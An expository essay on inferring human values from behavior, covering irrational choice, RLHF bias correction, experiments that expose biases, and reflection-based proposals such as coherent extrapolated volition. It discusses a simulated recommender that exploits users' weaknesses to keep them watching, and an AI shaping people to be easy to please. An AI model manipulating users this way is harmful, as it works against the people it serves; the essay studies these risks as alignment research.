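If we do know the planner, its flaws can help us learn people's values. *Human irrationality* reports that irrational people can be easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones, which Chan, Critch and Dragan had not expected. Suppose that people value sleep above scrolling by 1, 2 or 3 units. Perfectly rational people would sleep every night in all three cases, so we couldn't tell the cases apart. Noisily rational people would sleep on about 73%, 88% or 95% of nights, so we could tell how much more they value sleep by counting the nights they sleep.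 Chan and colleagues prove that in some decisions, noisily rational choices reveal the reward function completely while perfectly rational choices reveal nothing about it.

They found the same effect with systematic biases. In a driving simulation, a driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whether or not he cares much about speed. A shortsighted driver merges if he cares little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake if he cares a lot. With four possible reward functions, observing the most shortsighted driver reduced the uncertainty about which one he had by about as much as ruling out two of them. Observing the driver who planned furthest ahead left the uncertainty almost unchanged.

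*Human irrationality* covers only simulated people, because researchers can't check such a method on real people without already knowing what those people want. The advantage also depends on a precise model of the bias.

Uncertainty can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how people trade off one kind of mistake against another when they must choose between two actions without knowing all the facts. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of illness is above 20%. If she acts optimally, she considers a missed illness four times as bad as a needless treatment. If the tests were always conclusive, she would treat exactly the sick patients however she compared the two mistakes, so we couldn't learn the trade-off from her choices. The paper proves that with enough uncertainty we can identify the trade-off exactly, even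 for some people who don't decide optimally. Like the other positive results, this one depends on limits on how people can go wrong.

### Biased feedback in AI training

Companies now train language models on people's comparisons between answers, so shared human mistakes can pass directly into AI systems. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that these people's temporary states could shift their judgments in a consistent direction. Hiring more raters wouldn't average out such a shift, and training could amplify it. The paper presents this as a plausible, testable danger but doesn't measure its size.

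Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried to correct for such mistakes. The usual method gives each answer a score r and treats people as noisily rational, so that they prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

where β measures how reliably people choose the better answer. Normally β is the same for every comparison. Horter and colleagues asked another language model how likely it was that each choice reflected a cognitive bias, and lowered β when the answer was "very". A comparison with β near zero has almost no influence on the scores.

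In the training data, three choices out of four favored the biased answer. The corrected model can still learn to prefer the unbiased answer if each choice favoring it counts more than three times as much as each choice favoring the biased one. On a test with about thirty kinds of bias, the corrected model chose the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time. The same model chose it 42.4% of the time before training and about 1.7% after ordinary training on the biased data. With five biased choices to every unbiased one, the corrected model still chose the unbiased answer 53.5% of the time.

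The correction worked well only for biases that the model judging the choices could recognize. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, the corrected model was more accurate than the ordinary one by over 80 percentage points. For the four kinds that the judge could hardly recognize, the two models' accuracy differed by at most one point.

The judge therefore acts as the anchor, together with the twenty labeled examples of each bias that the researchers used to calibrate it on the larger dataset. Many of the test questions have checkable answers. One asks whether Linda, a former student activist, is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely than the first. There is no similar check for whether Ruth would rather scroll. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding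 what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but say they do it only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. The psychologists' standard of rationality is therefore the normative assumption.

### How alike are people's mistakes?

The proposal assumed that everyone has the same planner. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, tested 845 American adults for 17 biases, twice, three years apart. The typical person showed 10 of the 17, and nobody showed all 17. Education and other characteristics explained little of the difference between people. The number of biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated.

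Biases tended to occur together, but the average correlation between two of them was only 0.13, so one bias accounts for less than 2% of the variation in another. Still, in the published version, Stango and Zinman reduced 20 measures of biases and of attitudes to risk and time to four underlying factors. A person's biases were also fairly stable over the three years. These findings suggest a planner that has the same few parameters in everyone, with values that differ from person to person.

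Across countries, too, the differences seem to be mainly between individuals. For *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups*, Ruggeri, Ashcroft-Jones and colleagues (2023) tested nearly 5,000 people in 27 countries for ten biases. The share of people showing each bias ranged from 28% for one about delayed rewards to 70% for one about unknown odds, and the average person showed about three. Adults on low incomes were no more biased than people who had grown up poor and since done well. Similar rates in different groups could help an AI estimate how common a mistake is, but not whether Ruth makes it.

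An AI could try to measure Ruth's settings on tasks with known rewards, but her settings on one task may not carry over to another. Someone who makes sensible choices about delayed payments in a survey may still be unable to put down their phone at midnight. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, gave 1,279 people a set of decision-bias tasks and found only weak consistency among their answers. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, reviewed 108 studies that measured individual differences in 41 biases, and concluded that some other biases in the literature still lack reliable measures.

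The bias counts also depend on the standard used. Stango and Zinman define a bias as a departure from a benchmark in classical economics, such as choosing consistently over time, so anyone whose wants change between night and morning is biased by definition.

If people's planners differ, the builder has to identify a planner for each person, and the relabelling can also differ from person to person. The second account in the table could then be true of Ruth and the first of everyone else. A builder could still promise success for people who share a known planner, which may cover many people for many purposes, but the breaker needs only one person with a weakness that others don't share.

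### The danger of learning how people go wrong

A program that learns people's weaknesses can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day out of a thousand, and whose goal is to get the user to watch to the end. Each video matches the user's tastes to some degree, and also has tricks, such as cliffhangers, that match the user's weaknesses to some degree. The chance that the user finishes the video is

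e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user gains 10 − 100Δ_R² from watching, compared with doing something else.

Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.6, and another has Δ_R² = 0.15 and Δ_p² = 0.1. The user gains 5 from the first and finishes it 52% of the time, but loses 5 on the second and finishes it 78% of the time, so the system recommends the second.

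In the simulation, users finished 77% of the videos chosen by a system that had information about both their tastes and their weaknesses, and they lost about 2.4 a day. When a system always chose the video closest to their tastes, they finished 46% and gained about 3. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn people's values directly, instead of learning their biases and then deducing their values from their behavior.

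The helpful and harmful systems in the simulation had different goals, so the simulation doesn't show that knowledge of weaknesses is harmful in itself. It does suggest that the kind of knowledge matters among systems with the wrong goal. Of those that began with partial knowledge, the one that knew only tastes did the least harm at first, and the one that knew only weaknesses did the most. Gorman and Armstrong argue that an AI still in development is in a similar position, since its goal isn't yet the right one. The more it knows about how people behave, the more easily it can manipulate them.

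Gorman and Armstrong's advice is hard to follow because learning values still takes normative assumptions, which they expect developers to add gradually, by trial and error. The methods in this section tend to learn things in the order Gorman and Armstrong warn against. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, the program without an anchor became good at predicting people while learning nothing useful about what they wanted. The program with known rewards learned the planner before it began to infer anyone's unknown rewards. A company that wanted to keep Ruth scrolling could stop once its program had learned the planner.

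## Can interventions separate values from mistakes?

An AI that pools data on millions of people still has to wait for them to do something informative. It could instead change Ruth's surroundings and see how she responds, for example by charging her phone in the kitchen or letting her decide at noon to lock it that night.

We observe only the parts of a person's policy that their circumstances bring out. We can't tell from a thousand nights with the phone beside Ruth's bed what she would do if it were in the kitchen. Even a record of kitchen nights could mislead us, because she may leave the phone there only when she is exhausted and would have fallen asleep early anyway. If a coin toss decides each evening where the phone goes, she will be about equally tired on both kinds of night, so a difference in her bedtime that persists over many nights must come from the phone.

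By intervening, we can therefore learn parts of Ruth's policy that we can't learn by watching her. Whether interventions also let us separate her wants from her mistakes depends on what else we assume about her.

### Experiments on people who choose well

If a person always acts optimally, a few experiments are enough. Amin and Singh's algorithm works like a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs off the states and, in each pair, lets the person stay in one state or switch to the other. Each choice shows which of the two is better, and a single experiment can test all the pairs at once. With 64 states, six experiments find the best state and six more find the worst.

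The experimenter then offers a choice between staying in another state for certain and gambling between the best and worst states. When the agent is indifferent, the gamble's probability of reaching the best state equals the other state's value as a fraction of the distance from worst to best. Each round halves the uncertainty about every state, so seven rounds bring it below 1%, for a total of nineteen experiments.

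Nobody can rearrange a person's world this freely, so Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a 100-square grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best estimate they could get from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. They proved that an experimenter who always picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan.

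For noisily rational people, two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward functions that fit such a person's policy in one environment are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next state)

where λ is the known degree of randomness and the terms in v are the potential shaping that one environment can't rule out. The policy shows how attractive each action is overall, but not how much of the attraction comes from the action itself and how much from what follows. A second environment, where the same actions have different consequences, can separate the two.

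Suppose Ruth scrolls on half of her work nights. If she is noisily rational, with λ equal to 1 and no discounting, the pleasure of scrolling must equal the harm of a tired morning, but both could be 2 or both could be 20. In a holiday week she can sleep late, so scrolling no longer does her any harm, and she scrolls on 88% of nights. Under this model, the log odds of scrolling equal its advantage over sleep, which is now about 2. So the pleasure of scrolling is about 2, and so is the harm of a tired morning.

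But suppose that at night Ruth gives the next morning only a third of its proper weight. Then her behavior over the same two weeks implies that a tired morning makes her 6 worse off, since a third of 6 is 2, and that each late night before work leaves her 4 worse off overall. An AI following the first account would leave her alone on work nights, while one following the second would help her stop staying up late.

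A third experiment, in which Ruth makes a binding choice at noon for the coming night, could decide between these two accounts. If she weighs everything properly, she will choose sleep half the time, as before. If she underweights everything that isn't immediate, she will shrink the pleasure and the cost by the same factor, because both are now in the future. The advantage of scrolling is then (2 − 6)/3, or about −1.3, so she will choose sleep 79% of the time. But a woman who weighs everything properly and also enjoys feeling disciplined at noon could give the same answers.

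In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) report a similar experiment on real phone users. People who could set limits on their future screen time used their phones substantially less. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The experiment establishes the drop in use, but calling it a correction requires trusting people's judgment when they set the limit over their later desire to scroll.

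The newest method for choosing environments also depends on how well the person acts. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries each available environment in turn, then concentrates on those that should reveal most about the remaining uncertainty. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. It assumes that the demonstrator is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. If that assumption is wrong, the guaranteed accuracy gets worse in proportion to how far the demonstrator falls short of the optimum. We are trying to find out how far Ruth falls short, so we don't know this in advance.

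### What economists have to assume

Economists call a similar problem dynamic discrete choice. They infer what people want from a series of choices to predict how people would respond to untried changes, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares their methods with those of computer scientists and finds that the mathematics is nearly the same.

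To infer a reward function from choice probabilities, economists usually assume that they know how strongly people discount the future and that people's expectations match the real odds. They also need either a formula for rewards with few unknowns or, in every state, an *anchor action* whose reward they already know. In a study of serialized fiction, the anchor was quitting, which the researchers assumed gave the reader zero reward from then on. A model with the wrong anchor still fits the observed behavior perfectly, but it may fail in new circumstances.

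Economists can sometimes estimate the discount rate instead of assuming it. They look for something that changes a choice's future payoff but not its immediate payoff, and they call this an exclusion restriction. For example, Ruth's holiday changes her morning but not her fun at midnight. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved that one such restriction narrows the discount rate to a finite set of possible values, which may contain more than one. Many researchers had thought that one restriction was enough to determine the rate.

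Other results cover people who give extra weight to the present. For those who foresee their own bias, *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) found that exclusion restrictions usually identify both the ordinary discounting and the bias. But the estimates are imprecise, because these restrictions provide little information about the changes of mind typical of the bias. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) showed that when such people face a fixed end date, how their choices change over time also reveals their rewards. Each result assumes a particular kind of bias and then measures its strength.

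Economists can check their models by experiment. The survey cites studies in which a model fitted to people who had not received a treatment accurately predicted how others would respond to it. These checks test predictions of behavior, so a model could pass them while misjudging which choices are mistakes. The survey also notes that little work has been done on inferring the rewards of people who choose suboptimally.

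### Making people fail on purpose

Biechy and colleagues studied whether an observer can tell that a person is biased at all. In their model, a user chooses repeatedly among several options, such as video channels. Each option succeeds with a fixed probability that the user has to learn. She updates her beliefs about each option by Bayes' rule and chooses by *Thompson sampling*, drawing a plausible success rate for each option from her beliefs and picking the option with the highest draw. The observer sees which options she picks but not how they turn out.

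The bias affects what she notices. A user with a *static bias* takes a success for a success with probability u, and a failure for a success with probability v, whatever she expected. If an option's true success rate is μ, the rate she experiences is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

An unbiased user whose options really succeed at the rate ν has the same experiences with the same probabilities. If the two users start with the same beliefs, their beliefs and choices will keep the same probabilities however long the observer watches. A method that uses only their choices therefore can't tell them apart any better than guessing. In one of the paper's examples, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15. The biased user's four options succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time, and the matching unbiased user's succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time.

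A static bias can reverse the apparent order of the options. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, the experienced rate is 0.8 − 0.5μ, so the worst option seems best and the user tends to settle on it. Biechy and colleagues trained statistical classifiers on thousands of simulated histories, some with this bias, and the classifiers identified biased users about 50% of the time. An observer who also saw the outcomes could tell the two kinds of user apart.

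*Confirmation bias* depends on what the user expects. In the model, she always recognizes a success, but the more confident she is in an option, the more likely she is to mistake its failures for successes. If she expects a success rate of m, the probability that she notices a failure is at most C(1 − m)^p, where C > 0 and p > 1. Such a user can get stuck with a bad option forever. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users got stuck on an option that succeeded only half the time.

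The observer exposes this bias by assigning the user one option, making it fail many times in a row, and then letting her choose freely. Suppose she starts with the beliefs of someone who has seen five successes and one failure, so she expects a success rate of 83%. After sixteen forced failures, an unbiased user expects 5/22, or 23%, and will probably try something else. A strongly biased user has probably mistaken all sixteen failures for successes, so she expects 21/22, or 95%, and picks the same option again.

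The theorem has conditions. Biased and unbiased users must start the test with the same beliefs, and the biased user must already be confident in the option. If her beliefs amount to A successes and B failures, and the observer accepts an error rate of δ, the condition is

C · B^p · [1/(A + B)^p + 1/(A + B + 1)^p + …] ≤ δ/6

The left side is an upper limit on the probability that she ever notices a forced failure. With five successes and one failure, C = 0.01 and p = 2, it is about 0.002, well below the 0.017 limit for a 10% error rate. The theorem then guarantees that some finite number of failures is enough. The paper's formula gives 260 for this case, but in simulations 16 failures were enough to classify 95% of users correctly.

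Forced failures may not expose a static bias. Suppose a user misses half of her successes but never takes a failure for a success, so u is 0.5 and v is 0. She experiences every forced failure as a failure, as her unbiased double does, so no schedule of forced failures can distinguish them. Guaranteed successes should work better, because she would miss half of them, but the observer would have to suspect this kind of bias to choose that test.

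| What the observer does | User with a static bias | User with confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watches choices only | Can't detect the bias | Unknown |
| Forces failures | Can't detect the bias if v is 0; no general guarantee otherwise | Can detect it if the user is confident enough |

Biechy and colleagues also gave the observer's job to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model. When it saw only the choices, it was right between 49% and 51% of the time. When it also saw which failures the observer had forced, its yes-or-no verdicts were right 68% of the time at best. Its confidence scores were more informative, ranking a biased user above an unbiased one 92% of the time at best, so the model had picked up much of the evidence but set its yes-or-no threshold badly.

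In another test, Qwen3-4B played the user. It always reported successes correctly, but as its expectations rose, it reported up to 35% of failures as successes. The biased users in all the other tests were simulations that followed the paper's formula, so the results show that the test works if people behave as the formula describes, but they don't show whether people do.

### Why the theorem survives

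Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes the AI has the results of every possible experiment, so finding a bias by experiment doesn't contradict it. Ruth's reaction to an experiment is more behavior, and her full policy already includes what she would do after sixteen bad nights in a row. The planner that ignores what she wants fits that too, as do the rivals we get by relabelling reward functions. Brain scans would add another kind of evidence.

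Biechy and colleagues succeed because their observer starts with much less than a full policy and considers far fewer planners. It hasn't yet seen what the user does after many failures, so the test gives it new information. It also considers only two explanations, that the user sees outcomes correctly or that she has confirmation bias, and both assume that she wants successes and chooses by Thompson sampling. Without these assumptions, many explanations fit the same result. For example, a football fan who goes to every match of a team that has lost sixteen in a row may know the scores and love going anyway.

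Suppose an AI fills Ruth's feed with dull videos for sixteen nights and she keeps scrolling. By the paper's rule, she is biased. But she may be scrolling to avoid lying awake with her thoughts, in which case the videos never mattered much. Even if she is biased, the AI learns only that it shouldn't trust her choices, not which choices would have been better for her.

Interventions help with people like Tom, because an experimenter can arrange the rare situations in which he and Ruth behave differently, but no such situations exist for Nora.

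Even many experiments could reveal only part of Ruth's policy, because each one changes her before the next. Allcott and colleagues found that people who were temporarily paid to use social media less still used it less after the payments ended. Once Ruth has taken the money, nobody can find out what she would have done that month without it. Experimenters usually get around this by comparing groups of people, which shows how each group behaves on average.

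### The cost of testing people

Biechy and colleagues consider even sixteen failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, since people would get frustrated, lose trust or leave. They describe a softer version, in which the observer never chooses for the user and only makes the suspect option fail when the user picks it. Most unbiased users soon give up on the option, so the test ends early for them. In the simulations, this version took 27 rounds instead of 16, but it made unbiased users fail 9.6 times on average instead of 16.1. For one weaker form of the bias, it couldn't separate biased from unbiased users within 600 rounds, while the version with assigned choices needed about 24.

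The harm from testing also depends on how common the bias is. Suppose that 50 users in 1,000 have it, and that the softer test classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will flag about 47 biased users and just as many unbiased ones, and it will make the 950 unbiased users fail about 9,100 times in total. Biechy and colleagues suggest that an observer might learn enough from watching a whole population to test only the few users it can't classify.

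They argue that developers should never fabricate outcomes, and that safe tests need consent, low stakes and counterevidence that the user can check. But consent weakens this test. A user who knows that some failures are staged has good reason to ignore them, and the test would then classify her as biased. An AI could avoid this by showing Ruth true information, such as her own ratings of her mornings after late and early nights. If she reads the ratings and keeps scrolling, she may be ignoring the evidence, or she may have weighed it and decided that her evenings are worth it.

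## Can values be learned from reflection instead of behavior?

Experiments can't settle whether Ruth's scrolling is a mistake. We could instead define her values as what she would conclude about her evenings if she had plenty of time and good information, without trying to sort her habits into wants and mistakes.

Christiano would rather define value by "using the human policy to guide a process of deliberation" than infer some hidden structure behind what people do. When a reader suggested modeling people as agents with limited computing power, so that their easy choices would count for more than their hard ones, he was pessimistic about finding the right assumptions for such a model.

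The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of definition *indirect normativity*. It defines the goal as whatever a specified process of reflection would conclude, so nobody has to state the goal directly. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano writes such a goal as U(w), meaning how good he would judge the world w to be after an idealized process of reflection. An AI could pursue that goal without knowing at first what it contains, just as "the millionth digit of pi" refers to a definite digit before anybody has calculated it.

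### Why the theorems don't apply

A process of reflection supplies observations for a person's policy to respond to. It might give Ruth a quiet room, a shelf of books and a patient friend to argue with, and after a year ask her what an AI should do about her phone. In symbols:

aₜ = π(hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = D(hₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is everything that has happened to Ruth up to step t, and aₜ is what she does or says next. The process D determines what she experiences after that. Her answer to the process's question at the last step is the verdict, V(D, π).

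By Theorem 1, Ruth's policy is compatible with every reward function. But her verdict is one of the policy's outputs, so the policy and the reflection process together determine it. Nora has the same policy, so she would reach the same verdict in the quiet room. If a person's values are their verdict, Ruth and Nora have the same values, and the proof that no method can serve them both no longer works. This definition drops the premise that people have true reward functions that go beyond their behavior. An AI that doesn't have the whole policy still has to predict the verdict, but the theorems don't limit prediction.

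Reflection also works better for Tom than a rule about regret does. After a month of thinking, he would notice that he sounds like his father and say that he enjoys his late evenings. The AI would then leave his phone alone, without anyone having to write an exception for people with strict parents.

Someone who believes that Nora secretly loves her phone will still object that the AI gives her the wrong answer. To that person, reflection is only another way of gathering evidence, and it fails with Nora for the same reason the other ways do.

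### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version of the idea is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition*, what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, is box B.

An AI would extend this to harder questions by predicting what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more like the person he wishes he were, and had developed further in the company of other people, since nobody forms their values alone. The prediction could draw on a complete readout of Fred's brain, so unlike Christiano's approach, it need not rely on his policy alone.

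Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing. He hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that wish would grow stronger over the years. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the killing from Fred's volition.

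Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Ruth would readily agree that she wants more sleep, so that is a short distance. If the AI predicted that she would come to want something she can't even understand, the distance would be long.
- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is.
- *Muddle* is how far the person contradicts themselves, like someone who doesn't want a banana when they have one and complains when they don't.

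The AI would then combine the volitions of all of humanity and act where they agree. A strong and settled wish of 10% of people could outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60%. The AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Where humanity's future depends on decisions nobody has made yet, the AI should leave the options open. If the whole prediction is too chaotic, it should stop and fail visibly instead of guessing.

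Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, reserves this goal for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are already confident they can give it complicated goals. It recommends a more limited task for the first such system. It also acknowledges that terms like "know more" seem complicated and value-laden.

It also considers what to do if people's extrapolated wishes conflict. If they agree about avoiding extinction but not about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent extinction and let people choose their toppings. If they agree about nothing, the designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate and should think again. That advice is sensible, but designers who follow it are judging the process by its results, so they must already have some idea of what people value.

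### From an imagined person to a chain of real ones

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a goal based on reflection precisely enough that no one would have to interpret it. The definition starts from a record of one person's behavior and takes the simplest model that reproduces it. It then places the modeled person in a hypothetical environment with enormous computing power and as much time as they need, and at the end they output a number. The AI's goal is to make that number as large as possible. The AI only has to reason about how this process would probably end, not run it.

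The simplicity prior is only used here to predict what a person would do, which is easier than separating Ruth's wants from her mistakes because Occam's razor works well for prediction. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" standard, meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause a disaster. He did not consider it an adequate solution.

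Christiano and colleagues sketched a different version in an appendix to their 2021 report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. It assumes we can train an AI to answer clear factual questions honestly. People could not ask such an AI which action has the best consequences, because judging the distant future may require concepts nobody has yet. People therefore answer the questions they can and delegate the rest.

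Suppose Ruth's AI is considering whether to lock her phone. It predicts two possible Ruths for tomorrow, one who slept and one who scrolled. Ruth asks simple questions about each of them, such as whether she has eaten and how she feels, and picks the one to whom she would rather hand over the decision. This is her first delegate, H₁. The AI predicts whom H₁ would choose in turn, and so on:

Ruth → H₁ → H₂ → … → H_limit

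Each delegate has learned a little more than the one before. The AI chooses its action today by predicting how much the last delegate would like it. Any delegate may choose another person or a machine as the next delegate instead of her own future self, for example if she is about to die.

Christiano later explained why he changed the definition. The 2012 version was meant to be code that would produce the right number if it ran for long enough. But an AI might be capable enough to gain power and still be unable to reason about anything so abstract. The imagined person would also live in a world very unlike ours and might reach bad conclusions there, or just different ones. The 2021 version relies on predictions that a capable AI should be good at anyway. Some are simple predictions about people, and the others are about the future and would be needed by any AI seeking power. Ideally, the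 delegates would be just like the people who will actually exist.

The AI doesn't have to know in advance what the last delegate will value. Christiano and colleagues expect it to keep people safe, gather resources that would be useful whatever they decide, and wait. Their plan assumes, among other things, that keeping people safe and reasonably happy in the meantime is fairly easy, and that the people in the chain are "basically reasonable."

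Small errors could add up along the chain. Suppose each daily handover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error that nobody notices or corrects. The chance of at least one such error is about 31% after ten years and about 97% after a hundred. Christiano and colleagues regard this risk as unavoidable because ordinary life has the same structure. Ruth's choices today already affect who she will be tomorrow, and any hope that she will end up wise depends on a long series of these steps.

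### Who chooses the process?

The verdict V(D, π) depends on both D and π, but we can learn only π from Ruth's behavior. Someone has to choose D, and that choice is a normative assumption, like trusting regret or calm choices.

If we allow any process at all, we get something close to Theorem 1 again. Some process produces each possible verdict, since a process could output that verdict without using any information about Ruth. Yudkowsky made this point with a process in which we imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant and interpret the waving of its leaves, which isn't an extrapolation of Fred's volition even if we call it one.

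We can exclude such processes, along with hypnosis and flattery, but many respectable ones remain. We could try to choose among them by asking Ruth which she trusts. Her answer, however, comes from a very short process of reflection, namely asking her now. If we want her considered answer, we first need a process for considering it. We could look for a process that Ruth would approve of after going through it, but that might exclude very little:

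| Ruth spends a month | What she concludes | What she thinks of the month |
|---|---|---|
| With sleep researchers | She wants to be asleep by eleven | It taught her the facts |
| With writers who work at night | Late evenings are the best part of her day | It freed her from a fussy rule |
| Alone by the sea | Her working hours are the real problem | It gave her room to think |

All three processes pass the test. Ruth's policy contains all three answers, so knowing the policy perfectly doesn't help us choose.

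Even if Ruth were given every relevant fact and argument, which would seem fairer than any of these months, she would have to meet them in some order. Ten books can be read in about 3.6 million orders, and the first book may affect how she reads the others. Complete information also wouldn't tell her how to weigh pleasant evenings against rested mornings. SuperReasoner, the version of Joe with unlimited knowledge and self-control, had the same difficulty with cake and fruit. A mind that could hold every relevant fact might also be so unlike Ruth's that she would see no reason to accept its opinion of her evenings.

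The delegation procedure also leaves open details that could change the result, such as when the AI asks its question. At noon, Ruth would probably hand over to the version of herself who slept, but at one in the morning she might prefer the one who has just watched another video. Asking at noon each day may therefore produce a chain of rested Ruths who value rest, while asking at night may produce a chain of tired ones who each want to stay up another hour.

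One response is to use many processes of reflection and let the AI act only where they agree. All three Ruths would object if the AI drugged her to make her sleep, so it shouldn't. Her values would then be partially identified, as they were before, but the candidates would come from reasonable processes instead of reasonable planners. Somebody still has to choose which processes are reasonable. If they choose a broad set, the AI will rarely have permission to do anything, and if they choose a narrow one, the answer depends on who chose it.

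Armstrong's objection goes further. He argues that in ordinary life people's choices, statements, regrets and reflective conclusions roughly agree, so it hardly matters which we use to define values. But a powerful AI could take us into circumstances where they disagree entirely. He therefore thinks we need a theory of what human values are, and that judging methods by how reasonable they seem to us is not enough. A related difficulty for these proposals is that we can describe in advance how reflection might go wrong, for example through social pressure or isolation. We could not do that if its result were right by definition.

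A defender can answer that people choose the process with the judgment they have now, and that they would have to use the same judgment to assess Armstrong's theory. People may also agree more easily on a process than on its conclusions. Arbital's analogy is two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on an experiment to settle it. The analogy is limited, because the electron's mass doesn't depend on which experiment they choose.

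### Does deliberation bring people together?

If most reasonable ways of reflecting led to the same values, the choice between them would hardly matter. There is good evidence that people's first answers depend on how a question is asked. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews how answers change with a question's wording, its position, the order of the options and whether there is a middle option.

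In a classic case, an American survey of 1948 asked whether the United States should admit reporters from communist countries and whether the Soviet Union should admit American ones. About twice as many people were willing to admit the communist reporters if they had just answered the question about American reporters. In 1983 Schuman and Ludwig explained such effects by a norm of even-handedness, under which people who have claimed a right for their own side feel they should grant it to the other. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020) tested this effect and another with 25,640 people in the United States and eleven other countries. Both effects occurred where the researchers' theory predicted them, and one also appeared in some countries where the theory did not predict it.

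The people who heard the question about American reporters first may have reflected a little more and given a better answer, or they may have felt pressure to seem consistent. The experiment fits both explanations. To decide which answer is the considered one, we have to judge whether even-handedness is an insight or a distraction.

These were quick answers to strangers. A year of thought might remove the effect of the first question, or it might strengthen it if people look for reasons to support what they have already said. Some participants in Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study also changed their minds about the Allais gambles after hearing an argument. An AI that arranges a person's reflection would choose both the questions and the arguments, so it would have many opportunities to influence the result.

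Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a form of assisted reflection on a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot interviewed people about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It produced a card from each interview describing what the participant thought important in that situation. The cards were more specific than words like "freedom" or positions like "pro-choice." One described helping the person find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Participants then compared pairs of cards and judged which value was wiser for the situation. These judgments formed a network, which the researchers call a *moral graph*, in which the wisest values were those that others pointed towards.

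Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. People reported a clearer idea of what mattered to them after the interview. On the question about abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

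This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that people can agree on a process while disagreeing about the answer. But two people can both consider a graph fair without their values moving any closer together. The participants also went through one process with one kind of interviewer, and a different chatbot or question order might have produced a different graph. About 55 of the 500 did not feel well represented, which is a problem for a method that has to work for everyone.

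### Manipulation and people who reflect badly

Someone with a stake in what you conclude may try to influence your reflection. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. You watch a ten-second ad, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to you, so asking honest factual questions about each step would not reveal the manipulation.

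Their tentative defense relies on such ads being rare. Suppose Ruth could have seen any of a thousand ads that seem equally harmless to her. After 999 of them she would still care about her friends, her sleep and her work, but after one she would care only about paperclips. An AI that predicts all thousand futures can discount the paperclip future without understanding how that ad works.

The defense can also go wrong. Suppose that people reason well only in air like ours, and in most other mixtures of gases would slowly lose their minds without noticing. If an AI averaged over many possible atmospheres, it would treat sane reasoning as the suspicious exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. That seems reasonable for air, but it is another normative assumption, and it gives less guidance about conditions nobody has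 lived in.

The AI might find it easier to make future people easy to please than to serve them well. To remove that incentive, Christiano and colleagues propose that the people living in a possible future should not be the ones who judge it. This works less well if a delegate discovers that something went wrong in her own past. If she reports it, the AI might choose a different action today and she would never exist, so she has a motive to keep quiet. Christiano acknowledged he didn't know how to deal with this.

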